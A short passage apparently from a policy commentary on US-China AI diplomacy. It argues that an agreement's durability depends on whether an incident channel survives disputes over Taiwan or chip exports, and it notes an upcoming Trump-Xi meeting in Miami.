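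Confidence that an agreement would last should depend on how well smaller agreements survive disputes. It would be encouraging if the incident channel kept working during a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports, or if Congress made it harder for a new president to abandon an AI agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they define what counts as a serious incident and say who will answer the call, each side will at least be able to notice when the other fails to use the channel.
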